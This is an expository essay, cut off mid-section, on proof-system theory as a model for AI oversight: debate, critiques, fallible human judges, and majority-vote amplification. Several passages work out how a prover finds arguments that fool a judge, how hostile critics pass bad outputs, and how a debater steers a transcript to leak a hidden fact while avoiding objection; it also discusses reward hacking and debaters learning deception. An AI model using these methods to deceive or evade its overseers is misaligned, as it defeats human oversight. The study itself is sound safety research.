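# Fallible and Persuadable Human Judges and the Sound Verifier of Proof Systems

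## Background: what a proof system's verifier guarantees and where the human stands in the analogy

An interactive proof is an exchange of messages in which a powerful party, the prover, tries to convince a weaker party, the verifier, that a claim is true. The verifier does not trust the prover and usually could not settle the claim alone. Shafi Goldwasser, Silvio Micali and Charles Rackoff published the idea in 1985, and László Babai independently published a close relative the same year. Complexity theorists later proved that such a verifier can check claims far too hard for it to settle alone.

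Researchers who want to supervise AI systems more capable than their supervisors have used proof systems as a model. An AI system acts as the prover, and a human reads all or a small part of an argument and decides whether it holds up. The verifier in the theorems executes every check correctly, but people misread, get tired, share prejudices and are sometimes swayed by a persuasive speaker. How much of the guarantee remains depends on exactly what was guaranteed and which part of the proof system the human replaces.

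### Completeness and soundness

Suppose someone claims that 8,633 is the product of two smaller whole numbers. Finding them by hand means trying one divisor after another. A prover who already knows them can send 89 and 97, and the verifier then needs only one multiplication to check the claim. The pair is a *certificate*, a message that the prover offers as checkable evidence for the claim. No such pair exists for 8,641, which is prime. Even a brilliant, charming and dishonest prover cannot get the verifier to accept the same claim about 8,641, because the verifier checks only the product.

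The example has both of the properties that define a proof system. *Completeness* means that a true claim, honestly argued, wins acceptance with at least some stated probability. *Soundness* means that a false claim wins acceptance with at most some stated probability, *for every* strategy the prover might follow. With the factors, the two probabilities are 1 and 0. Other proof systems settle for less, and complexity theorists sort problems into classes by the kind of verifier that can handle them. ("Efficient" below means that the running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the length of the question, which theorists call polynomial time.)

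- NP contains the yes-or-no questions for which every "yes" has a short certificate that an efficient verifier can check without any randomness.
- MA (for Merlin and Arthur, the prover and the verifier) keeps the single certificate but lets the verifier toss coins and make occasional mistakes.
- IP lets the coin-tossing verifier also hold a conversation, with questions and answers over many rounds.
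- PSPACE contains the questions that a computer can settle with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it has to run. Adi Shamir proved that IP and PSPACE are the same class.

An NP verifier never accepts an invalid certificate. An MA or IP verifier may accept a false claim, but the probability of this has a known upper bound. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) uses the standard thresholds for MA. If the claim is true, some certificate makes the verifier accept with probability above 2/3, and if it is false, the verifier accepts any given certificate with probability below 1/3. The exact fractions matter little, because the verifier can widen the gap by repeating the check.

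*Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) gives a less mathematical example. A language model proposes a conference schedule and claims that it contains no conflicts. The organiser lists all J requirements (this speaker is free at that hour, these two sessions do not overlap), draws one at random, and checks it against the records. If the schedule has a conflict, the draw finds it with probability at least 1/J, so the model's chance of passing is at most 1 − 1/J, whatever it writes in reply. With 50 requirements that limit is 98 per cent, so one passed check is weak evidence, though its strength is known.

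Soundness must hold for every prover, including the worst one, so Zhang and colleagues write it as a supremum (the least upper bound) over all prover strategies. A verifier who judges ninety-nine arguments correctly but is always fooled by the hundredth has good average accuracy but no soundness on the claim that argument supports, because a prover is free to send it. In the schedule example, the ceiling of 1 − 1/J holds because the organiser draws at random from a complete list of requirements and checks against fixed records. If the organiser let the model suggest which requirements to check, the model could steer every check to a part of the schedule that was in order, and the ceiling would no longer hold.

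Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026), in *How to Avoid Debate*, distinguish statistical soundness, which holds even against a prover with unlimited computing power, from computational soundness, which holds against every prover that runs in polynomial time. Computational soundness is weaker, but it is still a strong guarantee because it covers every efficient strategy, including ones nobody has thought of yet.

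### The debate analogy of 2018

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) connected these classes to the supervision of AI. It proposes a zero-sum game in which two AI agents receive a question, each state an answer, and then take turns making short statements. A human judge reads the exchange and decides which agent gave the most true and useful information. That agent wins and the other loses.

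To find out how much such a game could achieve in principle, they replaced the human with an efficient algorithm H, which takes in text and returns true or false, and set no limit on the agents' abilities. What H can decide then depends on how many turns the agents get. In the formulas below, ∃ means "there is" and ∀ means "for all". One agent picks the values after ∃ to make H return true, and its opponent picks the values after ∀ to make H return false.

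| What H receives | Formula | Class |
|---|---|---|
| The question alone | H(q) | P, the questions an efficient algorithm can answer unaided |
| The question and one agent's answer or argument | ∃x. H(q, x) | NP |
| An argument and one rebuttal | ∃x ∀y. H(q, x, y) | Σ₂P, one level above NP |
| A debate whose length may grow with the question | ∃x₀ ∀x₁ ∃x₂ … H(q, x₀, x₁, x₂, …) | PSPACE |

Direct judging, where one system produces an output and a person approves or rejects it, corresponds to NP. A full debate corresponds to PSPACE, a result written as DEBATE = PSPACE. The proof is short because alternating "there is" and "for all", as a debate does, is a standard description of PSPACE.

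Their example of counting primes shows the gain. Suppose the question is how many primes lie below one million. The true count is 78,498, and Alice claims 78,500. She must also say how many lie in the lower half of the range, which fixes her figure for the upper half. Her two figures must add up to 78,500, so at least one is false, and Bob points to it. Alice then splits that half in two, Bob points again, and after about twenty rounds they disagree about one number. H checks whether that number is prime. With this test and some addition, H catches an error in a count it could not have carried out in the same time.

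The theorem has conditions that are easy to overlook when applying it to people. It assumes optimal play, which means Bob has to find the false half every time. Brown-Cohen and colleagues later wrote this into the definition of soundness for debate. Under that definition, if the claim is false and the prover opposing it follows the honest strategy, the verifier accepts with probability at most s, whatever strategy the prover defending it uses. The theorem also lets the designer choose H to suit the problem, but the designer has to work with a human judge as she is.

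Irving and colleagues called the complexity arguments only analogies. They based the proposal on a claim they described as empirical, that lying is harder than refuting a lie in the debate game. They supposed that above some threshold of judging ability, only the agents' strength limits debate, and they left the question of whether people are above that threshold to experiment.

### A critique as a certificate

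Critique is a middle option between direct judging and a full debate, in which one AI system produces an output and another, or the same one, points out what is wrong with it. A critique is a certificate for the claim "this output has a flaw". Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) set up their training tasks this way in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*. In one task, the model receives a question and an answer and must find a flaw. In another, it also receives a critique and must judge whether that critique is valid and helpful. The hope is that judging the critique is easier than judging the answer, just as confirming a bug in a program is easier than finding it.

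For some tasks, a verifier can be guaranteed to reject every false critique. One of the synthetic tasks that Saunders and colleagues used asks for true-or-false values that satisfy a long logical formula made of small clauses. A critique claims that the proposed values fail to satisfy one clause, and the verifier can check this by looking up a few values. Their main task, summarising some aspect of a text, has no such guarantee. In one case, the text was a story set in the video game Minecraft, the model's summary placed it in a medieval kingdom, and the critique was that the summary should mention the video game. The complaint is fair, but no procedure establishes that. A person has to agree with it, and a person may also agree with a complaint that has no merit.

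Even if a judge can check critiques perfectly, a valid critique can only show that an output is bad. Showing that the output is good would require establishing that no valid critique exists, which no single message can do. A critic's silence establishes this only if the critic would have found and mentioned any flaw. Saunders and colleagues found no clear trend of their models' critiques catching up with the models' own ability to tell good answers from bad ones, and concluded that even large models may have relevant knowledge that they do not put into critiques. Silence is therefore weaker evidence than it looks. A critique may also be wrong in a way the judge cannot see, so someone may need to criticise the critique, and someone else may need to criticise that criticism. Irving and colleagues describe debate as the natural limit of this series.

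### Two places for the human

The human in these proposals can occupy either of two positions, and authors who use the same vocabulary often have different positions in mind.

In the work of Zhang and colleagues, the human *is* the verifier. The organiser draws the requirement, reads the records, compares the times and decides whether to accept. Whether the schedule has a conflict does not depend on what the organiser thinks, and the model covers only statements that are definitely true or false in this way. A human error is therefore a failure to carry out a check correctly, which may lead the organiser to accept a false claim or reject a true one.

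In the work of Brown-Cohen and colleagues, and of Chen and colleagues, the verifier is an exact procedure and the human is an *oracle* that the procedure consults. In complexity theory, an oracle is a black box that answers a question in one step without showing how it reached the answer. Brown-Cohen and colleagues consider an AI system that drafts a long legal contract, where only human judgment can settle whether each passage does what it should. They imagine a very long computation that consults human judgment at many points and ends in a verdict. Running it in full would be impractical, so their protocols have two competing provers argue about what the verdict would be, and the verifier asks a person only a small, fixed number of questions. The human answers *define* what is correct, so the basic model has no notion of a wrong answer.

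Theorems about a human verifier and theorems about a human oracle do not transfer to one another. In the classical results, the verifier is an algorithm with the whole problem in view. In the proof that IP = PSPACE, the computation is rewritten as statements about polynomials over a finite number system, and the verifier tests those polynomials at random points. This method fails with a human oracle, because a contract lawyer's judgments cannot be rewritten as a polynomial, and most of the random points would not correspond to any question she could be asked. Brown-Cohen and colleagues point out that the theorem itself becomes false once computations may consult a black box, as does the PCP theorem, which lets a verifier test a suitably encoded proof by reading only three randomly chosen bits. Chen and colleagues cite a further impossibility result by Barbara, Chiesa and Guan. If the outcome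 depends on every oracle answer being right, a verifier who faces one prover has to check every answer and saves nothing. DEBATE = PSPACE still holds with an oracle, because H can consult it in the last step without disturbing the alternation of moves before it. This is a large part of why theorists of AI oversight turned to two provers.

A theorem about a human oracle also doesn't establish that a human would be a sound verifier. It limits the chance that the verifier accepts something that a full but impractical round of human consultation would have rejected. If careful lawyers would approve a clause that ruins their client even after a complete reading, the protocol approves it too and is still sound. Using a human as the verifier requires a limit on how often people accept what is false by some outside standard, which the theorem doesn't provide. A theorem about schedules and records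 also can't help much in deciding whether a contract is fair if there is no fact about fairness apart from what people would judge on reflection.

Suppose a reviewer reads 10:15 as 10:45 and so misses an overlap. If she is the verifier, she has accepted a false claim, but if she is an oracle whose answers define the truth, there was no overlap and the claim is true.

Some researchers keep the oracle but drop the assumption that it is always right. *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, a 2025 post from the UK government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), models the human as a function H from questions to probability distributions over answers, and the computation that consults the human as M. The claim to support is then "M(H) is safe". Safety is defined independently of H's answers, so those answers can be wrong, and M must be built so that its result is safe anyway. How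 hard that is depends on the kind of mistake H makes.

### Random, systematic and induced error

A *random error* varies independently from one judgment of the same question to the next. For example, a cashier might count the coins in a drawer and get £83.40, then count again and get £83.60. The mistakes have no common cause, so a few more counts will usually establish the correct total.

A *systematic error* recurs when the same person judges the question again or when someone else judges it. Shoppers feel that £9.99 is much lower than £10. Looking again does not help, nor does asking a friend, who feels the same. Irving and colleagues worried that debate judges would show one such error, belief bias, which is the tendency to rate an argument by whether one already believes its conclusion. UK AISI's research agenda *Computational Complexity Theory* describes human judges' biases as highly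 correlated over time and between judges.

An *induced error* is one that the prover causes through its choice of argument, framing or question. For example, a car dealer quotes the monthly payment and passes quickly over the number of months, and a buyer who would have refused the total price signs. "Induced" describes where an error comes from, while "random" and "systematic" describe how it behaves when the judgment is repeated, so an induced error can also be random or systematic. The buyer's error is systematic because most buyers share the weakness that the dealer exploits.

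In the UK AISI post, random error means that the human judge, H, usually answers a question correctly but sometimes does not, and systematic error means that H usually answers it wrongly. Induced error arises because the provers influence which questions reach H. The post warns that the questions trained debaters would bring to people could lie almost entirely within the small fraction of ordinary questions that people get wrong. A person with an excellent record on ordinary questions could then be wrong most of the time.

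A small experiment by Irving and colleagues shows this pattern with a machine as the judge. They trained a neural network to recognise handwritten digits from six visible pixels, and it was right 59.4 per cent of the time when the pixels were chosen at random. The network always gave the same answer for the same pixels, so none of its mistakes were random in the sense used here, although they were spread fairly evenly over the digits. Then two programs took turns choosing the pixels for the same network, one arguing for the true digit and one for a false digit. Accuracy rose to 88.9 per cent when the network only had to say which of the two claimed digits fitted better, and to 74.4 per cent when it still had to choose among all ten, which is evidence in favour of debate. But the lies that still succeeded clustered on 8 and 9, where it was easy to pass a 5 off as an 8 or a 4 as a 9.

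A prover can induce error without meaning to deceive. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) argues that when AI systems carry out safety research, optimisation pressure alone concentrates their mistakes among those that human reviewers are least likely to catch. A process that keeps what reviewers approve and removes what they object to will leave behind the errors they do not notice.

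Views about how much of the proof-system guarantees survives differ largely in which of these errors they allow. The most pessimistic view is that the prover can induce errors without limit, so no soundness remains. A far more hopeful view allows little besides random error. Zhang and colleagues allow errors from any cause, as long as there is a known limit on how often each check goes wrong, whatever the prover replies. Those who take full human deliberation as the standard count its systematic errors as part of that standard. Chen and colleagues accept wrong answers from any cause if there are few of them and the conclusion would have been the same without them.

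## The view that a persuadable judge leaves no soundness

A pessimist about human judges can accept that they are very good at rejecting false claims. Even a judge who rejects 99.9 per cent of the arguments for false claims gives no protection against a prover that can find an argument the judge would accept.

### Average accuracy and the worst certificate

For a given false claim, let a(w) be the probability that the judge accepts the claim after reading certificate w. Her error rate in an ordinary test, δ, is the average of a(w) over the certificates in the test. Her soundness error is the maximum of a(w) over every certificate the prover could send.

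These two numbers can differ greatly. Suppose two judges, Maria and Joan, both have δ = 0.001. Maria's attention lapses at random, once in a thousand arguments, and she then accepts whatever is in front of her. Every certificate is equally likely to fool her, so her soundness error is also 0.001. Joan never lapses, but one certificate in a thousand contains a trick that works on her every time, so her soundness error is 1. A test that shows each certificate once would give both judges a score of about 99.9 per cent.

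The pessimist thinks people are more like Joan, and there are so many possible messages that it is hard to believe none of them would work. With a vocabulary of 10,000 words, there are 10²⁰⁰⁰ strings of 500 words. Nearly all are gibberish, but if one in 10¹⁰⁰ would convince her, that leaves 10¹⁹⁰⁰ convincing strings. A verifier that multiplies two proposed factors rejects every wrong pair by the same rule, however many there are, but nobody has a rule like that for reading prose.

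An average is less of a problem for completeness than for soundness. Zhang and colleagues cite the Self-Proving Models of Amit and colleagues (2025), which learn to prove to a fixed, hand-specified verifier that their answers are correct. The verifier's soundness has to hold against every prover, while the model's success in convincing it is averaged over a distribution of inputs. This is reasonable because a model that fails to prove 5 per cent of its correct answers is a bit less useful, and no adversary chooses which 5 per cent. If a test score is the only evidence that a human judge is reliable, soundness is an average too.

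### How many tries a prover needs

Suppose a fraction δ of the certificates for a false claim would convince Joan, and a prover tries n of them, drawn independently. Each one fails with probability 1 − δ. All n fail with probability (1 − δ)ⁿ, so the prover finds at least one that works with probability

1 − (1 − δ)ⁿ.

With δ = 0.001, the prover succeeds 9.5 per cent of the time with a hundred tries, 63 per cent with a thousand, and 99.3 per cent with five thousand. When δ is small, (1 − δ)ⁿ is close to e^(−δn), so the prover's chance of success depends on how n compares with 1/δ. If the judge is ten times more reliable, the prover has to try ten times as many certificates for the same chance of success. A prover with unlimited computing power can try every possible certificate, so it succeeds whenever a convincing one exists, however small δ is.

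A prover with a good enough model of Joan can test arguments on it in private and submit only one that works, so Joan need not see the failures. This wouldn't help against Maria, because her lapses have nothing to do with what she reads. The prover would have to keep submitting arguments to Maria herself and hope she lapses.

The formula uses the same δ for every false claim, but δ probably varies between claims. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) gives a measured example of how much such variation can matter, for a model looking for correct answers rather than convincing false ones. Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small language model from Meta, solved competition mathematics problems 27 per cent of the time on average. If every problem were equally hard, ten tries would solve 96 per cent of them. Ten tries actually solved 61 per cent, because the model almost never solved 44 of the 128 problems.

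Convincing falsehoods could cluster in the same way. For example, δ could be 0.1 for one false claim in a hundred and zero for the rest, which again averages 0.001. A prover given a randomly chosen false claim can almost never get it accepted. A prover that can choose its claim will pick one where δ is 0.1, and has a 90 per cent chance of success within 22 tries. An AI system that must defend one particular plan is closer to the first prover, and one that decides what to propose is closer to the second.

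None of this requires an intention to deceive. In the setting that Iyengar analyses, a model produces N candidate answers, each correct with probability p, and a verifier accepts correct ones with probability τ and wrong ones with probability f. The system submits one of the accepted answers at random. Writing s = τp + f(1 − p) for the chance that the verifier accepts any given candidate, the probability of submitting a correct answer is

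(τp / s) × (1 − (1 − s)ᴺ).

The first factor is the share of accepted answers that are correct, and it doesn't depend on N. The second is the chance that the verifier accepts at least one answer, which rises towards 1 as N grows. With p = 0.1, τ = 0.9 and f = 0.1, half of what the verifier accepts is wrong, and more sampling doesn't improve that. If the model can't solve the problem, p is 0 and the chance that the verifier accepts a wrong answer is 1 − (1 − f)ᴺ, as before.

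A pass becomes less reliable as the search for it gets longer. In *Mining or Synthesis?*, Rao, Yu and colleagues (2026) sorted mathematics problems by how many attempts a model needed to produce both solutions that passed an automatic verifier and solutions that failed. Human experts then re-marked a sample of the passes. They judged 28 per cent wrong where the model had needed two attempts, 35 per cent where it had needed three or four, and 49 per cent where it had needed five to eight. Repeated failure is evidence that the model cannot solve the problem, so an eventual pass is more likely to be the verifier's mistake. If a verifier passes all correct solutions and 5 per cent of wrong ones, about 5 per cent of passes are false when the model solves the problem half the time, and about 49 per cent are false when it solves the problem one time in twenty.

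The verifiers in these studies are programs and language models, so their error rates don't carry over to people. But some of them err the way Joan does. Iyengar reports that a third of the wrong answers on one mathematics benchmark fooled at least six of eight language models acting as judges, which would be very unlikely if their errors were independent.

### The two error rates of a judge of critiques

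A judge who decides whether an output is acceptable by reading criticisms of it can make two errors. She can accept a bogus flaw and reject a good output, or dismiss a real flaw and accept a bad one. For the claim "this output is good", *Trust but Verify* (2026) calls the first error a failure of completeness and the second a failure of soundness. The labels swap for the claim "this output has a flaw", which is the claim a critique serves as a certificate for. Both errors become more common as the verifier nears the limit of its competence. In that study, language models played both prover and verifier, and the answers the verifier accepted on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard expert questions, were hardly more accurate than the ones it rejected.

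Both errors were already a practical concern when OpenAI trained a model to criticise code. McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, found that longer critiques caught more real bugs but contained more invented bugs and trivial complaints. They warned that an invented bug could lead a human reviewer into a mistake she would not have made alone. They added a setting for critique length, which lets the user trade missed bugs against invented ones.

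Average error rates understate the problem once the critic or the author can choose what the judge sees. Suppose the judge accepts 2 per cent of bogus flaws, and dismisses the real flaw in 5 per cent of bad outputs even after an honest critic points it out. A hostile critic facing a good output tries n bogus flaws on a model of the judge and submits one that works, if any does. A hostile author does the same with n bad outputs. If the candidates are independent, the error rates change with n as follows.

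| Candidates each side tries | Good outputs condemned | Bad outputs passed | Correct verdicts, if half the outputs are good |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 5% | 96.5% |
| 10 | 18% | 40% | 71% |
| 50 | 64% | 92% | 22% |
| 200 | 98% | over 99.9% | 1% |

At fifty candidates, the judge does much worse than a coin flip because the critic and the author have stopped bringing her the cases she gets right, not because she has become less careful.

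Being stricter about which flaws she accepts does not solve this, because it protects good outputs but makes it easier to get bad ones past her. Suppose she demands more evidence and now accepts only 0.2 per cent of bogus flaws but dismisses 20 per cent of real ones. In ten tries, the hostile critic then has a 2 per cent chance of getting a good output rejected, but the author has an 89 per cent chance of getting a bad one past her.

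The independence assumption may overstate the attackers' chances, since fifty bogus flaws in the same paragraph could all fail for the same reason. But even a weak filter can make a difference. To produce training material, McAleese and colleagues paid contractors to plant bugs in code and asked them to check that an AI critic missed each bug at least once in three attempts. The team did not strictly enforce this rule, but the bugs still became noticeably subtler and harder for both the critic and the researchers to find.

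### A debate that ends on the judge's mistake

Debate was supposed to improve on a single critique because an opponent can respond. But the theorem behind it, DEBATE = PSPACE, is only useful if the judge answers the last question correctly.

The prime-counting debate from the background section shows what happens if the judge is occasionally wrong. Suppose the judge, H, recognises primes with a well-known shortcut, which passes an odd number n above 1 if n divides 2ⁿ⁻¹ − 1. Every odd prime passes, but so do a few composites, the first of which is 341 (11 × 31). There are 245 such composites below one million, so H classifies about 99.98 per cent of the numbers in that range correctly.

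Alice now claims that there are 78,743 primes, which is the true count of 78,498 plus 245. Whenever she splits a range, she reports how many numbers in each half H would call prime. Her figures always add up, and wherever Bob points, they end on a single number about which Alice and H agree, so Bob cannot win. An honest Alice who claims 78,498 loses, because Bob can keep pointing to the half that contains 341 until only that number is left. She says that it is composite, and H says that it is prime. With best play on both sides, the judge gives the wrong answer every time, despite being right about individual numbers 99.98 per cent of the time.

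The theorem still holds here, because best play finds the answer that H's judgments imply, which is 78,743. The designer of a mathematical debate could switch to a better test, but the designer of a debate about a legal contract has no second test and doesn't know which claims the judge gets wrong, as H does with 341.

Irving and colleagues did not claim to have ruled this out. They assumed that truth has an advantage over lies, treated that as an empirical question, and listed several worries that are versions of the pessimist's argument. Strong debaters would probably learn to play on the judge's tendency to believe conclusions she already likes, which would help if the tendency is easier to reduce than to amplify, and do harm otherwise. They also considered a system that talks a person into something dangerous through text alone. As a defence, they suggested keeping each statement short,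 so that the manipulation takes many turns and the opponent has time to expose it, although the opponent must still persuade the same judge to do so.

They also considered rewarding both agents for honesty instead of making them compete, and found that this was worse. The designer has no prior definition of honesty to reward, so the two agents could agree on a consistent set of lies. That leaves competition for the judge's approval, which they admitted sounds a lot like training for deception.

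### Nayebi's criticism

Aran Nayebi, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, objects in *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment* (2026) that debate "relies critically on exact verification by a correct and unbiased human judge". An earlier version, *Barriers and Pathways to Human-AI Alignment* (2025), argues that methods from interactive proofs suit problems with a precise mathematical statement, where the verifier can check the exact point of disagreement. Brown-Cohen and colleagues adapted debate to human judgment by requiring the honest prover to be efficient too. In Nayebi's view, this leaves out cases where a system finds a good strategy efficiently but the computation behind it has no record short enough for a person to check.

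The remark about the judge is an observation in an introduction, and no theorem supports it. It is fair to the 2018 result, as the composites that H calls prime illustrate, but it is too broad for the later protocols because it doesn't separate inexact answers from biased ones. In one protocol from Brown-Cohen and colleagues, the verifier asks the human oracle the same question many times and averages the answers, so no single answer has to be exact. Nayebi's own comparison of frameworks also marks debate as robust to noisy messages or judgments. Averaging doesn't remove bias, however, because it only gives a more precise estimate of the biased answer.

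One of Nayebi's theorems supports the pessimist more than the remark does. It concerns agents who try to reach agreement by sampling from one another's beliefs. If two agents' beliefs differ by a small amount ν, in some cases they need on the order of 1/ν samples before they can begin. When the difference lies in one rare and dangerous situation, ν can be so small that the number of samples grows exponentially with the number of possible situations. Nayebi concludes that in a large enough space of tasks, some reward hacking (a system scoring well on what its overseers measure while failing at what they want) is unavoidable, and that overseers should concentrate their checks where a failure would do the most harm.

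The same arithmetic limits what anyone can learn about a judge by testing her. A tester needs about 3,000 random trials without a failure to show, with 95 per cent confidence, that fewer than one in a thousand false certificates fools her. If exactly one in a thousand does, a prover that tries 3,000 has a 95 per cent chance of finding one that fools her. The tester therefore needs about as many trials as the prover, and also has to pay for a person's time.

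### A correct verdict with a steering transcript

Everything so far concerns wrong verdicts. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) examines what a debater can do even when the verdict is right. In its example, the question is whether a bridge is unsafe. The bridge is unsafe, and a debater can win by showing this with true evidence. But the debater has more evidence than it needs, so it can choose evidence that suggests neglected maintenance is the cause, which nobody asked about.

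They give the debater two objectives. The *task objective* is to win. The *latent objective* is anything else it wants from the exchange, which it pursues only through strategies that keep its chance of winning above a set level. They then calculate how far the debater can pursue the latent objective under this constraint in Brown-Cohen and colleagues' protocol for a human oracle whose answers vary.

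That protocol concerns a computation of T steps, each of which writes a 1 or a 0 with some probability. The debate goes through the steps in order.

1. Debater A reports an estimate of the probability that the next digit is 1.
2. A random number that neither debater controls alone turns the estimate into an actual digit.
3. Debater B may stop the debate and dispute the estimate. The verifier then samples that step many times and rules against A if the estimate is off by at least 1/(4d).
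4. If B never objects, the last digit is the verdict.

The number d is about 150K, where K measures how much small errors in the individual steps can affect the final result. Some tolerance is unavoidable because both debaters estimate the probabilities from samples and will never agree exactly. A can use this tolerance to shift its estimates according to a hidden fact Q, which is either +1 or −1. In every round, A adds a small amount Δ to its honest estimate if Q is +1 and subtracts Δ if Q is −1. As long as Δ is below 1/(16d), an honest B will almost never have grounds to object, and A's chance of winning stays within about 1.3 percentage points of the probability that the undisturbed computation accepts.

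The digits now carry a faint trace of Q. Holland and colleagues measure it by mutual information, the number of bits by which seeing the transcript reduces uncertainty about Q. If h is the uncertainty at the start (one bit when both values are equally likely), the disclosure is at least on the order of

h × min(1, Δ²T).

It grows in proportion to the number of rounds until the transcript has revealed a substantial share of the secret. Δ is squared because a coin with a slight bias Δ reveals only about Δ² bits per toss. (The paper's discussion has ΔT at one point, but the theorem and its proof have Δ²T.) The result assumes that no step's outcome is nearly certain and that there is real doubt about Q at the start. If B disputes an estimate, the verifier sees the estimate itself, which will usually reveal Q completely.

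In practice, the leak is slow. With K = 1, d is 150 and Δ must stay below 1/2,400, so Δ²T reaches 1 only after about 5.8 million rounds. The protocol is meant for very long computations and could run for that many rounds, but such a slow leak is very different from a debater dropping hints about maintenance.

The theorems also don't show that anyone's beliefs change. They measure information in the transcript, whether or not the verifier notices it or interprets it correctly. A person reading millions of digits would not see that the ones were 0.04 percentage points too common unless she knew what A was doing and ran the statistics. A footnote in the paper suggests instead measuring how close the verifier's beliefs come to a target the debater chose, but none of the theorems use that measure. The measure they do use also doesn't separate manipulation from ordinary informativeness. In an appendix,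 an honest search program reveals a hidden fact about its data just by returning a correct answer, because correct answers are more common in one half of the data than in the other.

The result does establish that limiting wrong verdicts does not limit everything a prover can do with a judge's attention. A partial remedy is to let B also object to a steady drift over the last W rounds. A debater that keeps up a bias of at least 1/(d√W) then wins at most one time in 150, while an unbiased debater with a true claim still wins at least three times in five. However, the verifier has to re-examine W steps instead of one, and the check detects only drift in a constant direction. A debater that adds Δ in odd rounds and subtracts it in even ones would leave the average almost unchanged and still mark the transcript.

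### Bounded provers and imperfect search

The natural reply to the pessimist is that no real prover tries every certificate. AI systems have limited computing power, and their training finds some strategies and misses others. Irving and colleagues made the same point about debate, where practical agents will only approximate optimal play. They hoped that such agents would sometimes miss an argument but would not try to mislead, and conceded that this hope was far from a solid argument.

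The reply has some mathematical support. Iyengar proves that a verifier's false acceptances lower the rate of correct submissions by at most Nδ, where N is the number of arguments the prover tries and δ is the verifier's average false-acceptance rate. If people accept one false argument in a million and the prover tries a thousand, the loss is at most 0.1 percentage points. Joan is then nearly as good as a sound verifier, even though her soundness error is still 1. The pessimist's conclusion holds when N is large compared with 1/δ, but not when N is small.

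Cryptographers routinely rely on computational soundness, which protects only against cheating provers with limited computing power, and people trust it to protect their bank accounts. But it depends on the difficulty of particular problems that mathematicians have tried and failed to solve efficiently for decades. Nobody has identified a comparable reason why it should be hard to find an argument that fools a person, and advertisers seem to find such arguments.

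Counting random tries can also overstate how hard the judge is to fool. Suppose a false argument convinces her only if the prover gets ten yes-or-no choices right, such as whether to open with a statistic or whether to concede a minor point. One combination in 1,024 works, so δ is about 0.001, and blind guessing takes about a thousand tries. If the prover can see her confidence rise a little with each right choice, it can test the choices one at a time and needs only about eleven tries. Training on graded human ratings gives the prover this kind of feedback, and much more of it than accept-or-reject verdicts would.

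Training may also settle on honest arguments, and never find the false ones that would have persuaded the judge, if the honest ones earn approval just as reliably and are easier to find. How rare convincing falsehoods are, and how easily training finds them, are therefore partly empirical questions, and researchers have begun to measure both by training models against human approval. A favourable result would hold for the provers tested but not necessarily for stronger ones, which are the reason for wanting a soundness guarantee.

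## The view that random error can be repeated away

The pessimist's argument is about mistakes that a prover can find and exploit. If a judge's mistakes are random, the prover has nothing to find, and overseers can make them rarer by asking the same question several times and taking the majority answer, which computer scientists call amplification. An optimist about random error concludes that human fallibility multiplies the work of oversight by a modest factor but does not weaken its guarantees.

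### Amplification by majority vote

Suppose a prover sends a false argument and n people judge it separately. Each wrongly accepts it with probability ε, independently of the others. The expected share of wrong votes is ε, and the majority goes wrong only if the actual share reaches one half. Hoeffding's inequality is a standard limit on how far an average of n independent quantities between 0 and 1 is likely to stray above its expected value:

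P(average ≥ expected value + t) ≤ e^(−2nt²).

Here t is the gap between ε and one half, so

P(majority wrong) ≤ e^(−2n(½ − ε)²).

With ε = 0.2, the right-hand side is e^(−0.18n). It falls below one in a million once 0.18n exceeds 13.8, the natural logarithm of a million, which first happens at n = 77. This bound overestimates the probability of error. An exact calculation shows that 51 judgments would be enough, and that the majority vote of 77 judgments is wrong only about twice in a billion cases.

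Extra safety is cheap. Reducing the error from one in a million to one in a trillion takes 154 judgments instead of 77. People who are nearly as often wrong as right are much more expensive:

| Error in each judgment | Judgments that bring the majority's error below one in a million |
|---|---|
| 10% | 44 |
| 20% | 77 |
| 30% | 173 |
| 40% | 691 |
| 49% | 69,078 |

The error rate in this calculation has to hold for the particular argument the prover sends, not just on average. Maria's random lapses meet this condition, but Joan falls for certain arguments every time, so asking her about one of them 77 times only repeats the mistake.

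A panel of different people might still make up for Joan's weaknesses. If only a fifth of the population would fall for each argument that fools her, a panel of 77 people picked at random will almost always reject it. Joan's error is systematic when the overseer keeps asking her, but it behaves like a random error when each vote comes from a new person.

### Long computations with noisy answers

Checking a long contract might take a thousand questions. If each answer is wrong with probability 0.2, the chance that all thousand are right is about one in 10⁹⁷. Feige, Raghavan and colleagues worked out in *Computing with Noisy Information* (1994) how much repetition such a procedure needs. Suppose it asks d questions and should fail with probability at most Q. It is enough for each majority vote to fail with probability at most Q/d, because the d chances of failure then add up to at most Q. The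 number of votes per question grows with the logarithm of d/Q. For a 1 per cent chance of failure, Hoeffding's inequality gives 64 votes per question for a thousand questions and 103 for a million.

Some problems don't need this logarithmic factor. Feige and colleagues describe a knockout tournament to find the best of N teams when the better team sometimes loses a game. Pairs play one game in the first round, three in the second, five in the third, and so on. Most of the pairings are in the early rounds, where each takes only a few games, and the best team faces its later opponents in longer series, which it is less likely to lose. The tournament takes about 3N games, compared with N − 1 if the better team always won.

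Other problems do need the logarithmic factor. To decide whether the number of "yes" answers among N is odd, a procedure needs on the order of N log N noisy answers, because one mistake anywhere reverses the result. *A Unified Lower Bound on the Noisy Query Complexity of Boolean Functions* (Gu, Li and Xu, 2026) proves a general version of this. Let I be the number of single answers whose reversal would change the result, averaged over every possible set of answers. Any procedure that works with noisy answers then needs at least on the order of I log I of them. The optimist's claim that noise adds only a modest factor is well supported, since repetition never multiplies the number of answers needed by more than a logarithmic factor. The constants can be modest too. According to *Optimal Bounds for Noisy Sorting* (2023), sorting a long list with comparisons that are wrong 20 per cent of the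 time takes at least 3.6 times as many comparisons as with perfect ones.

These results also cover some errors that a prover induces. The procedures of Feige and colleagues still work when an adversary sets the error rate separately for each question, up to a fixed limit below one half. If the errors stay independent, a prover whose rhetoric raises people's error rate from 5 to 20 per cent only forces the overseer to collect a few more votes.

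### Why the prover has to commit first

The number 77 also depends on the order of events. The prover must settle on its argument before anyone picks the reviewers.

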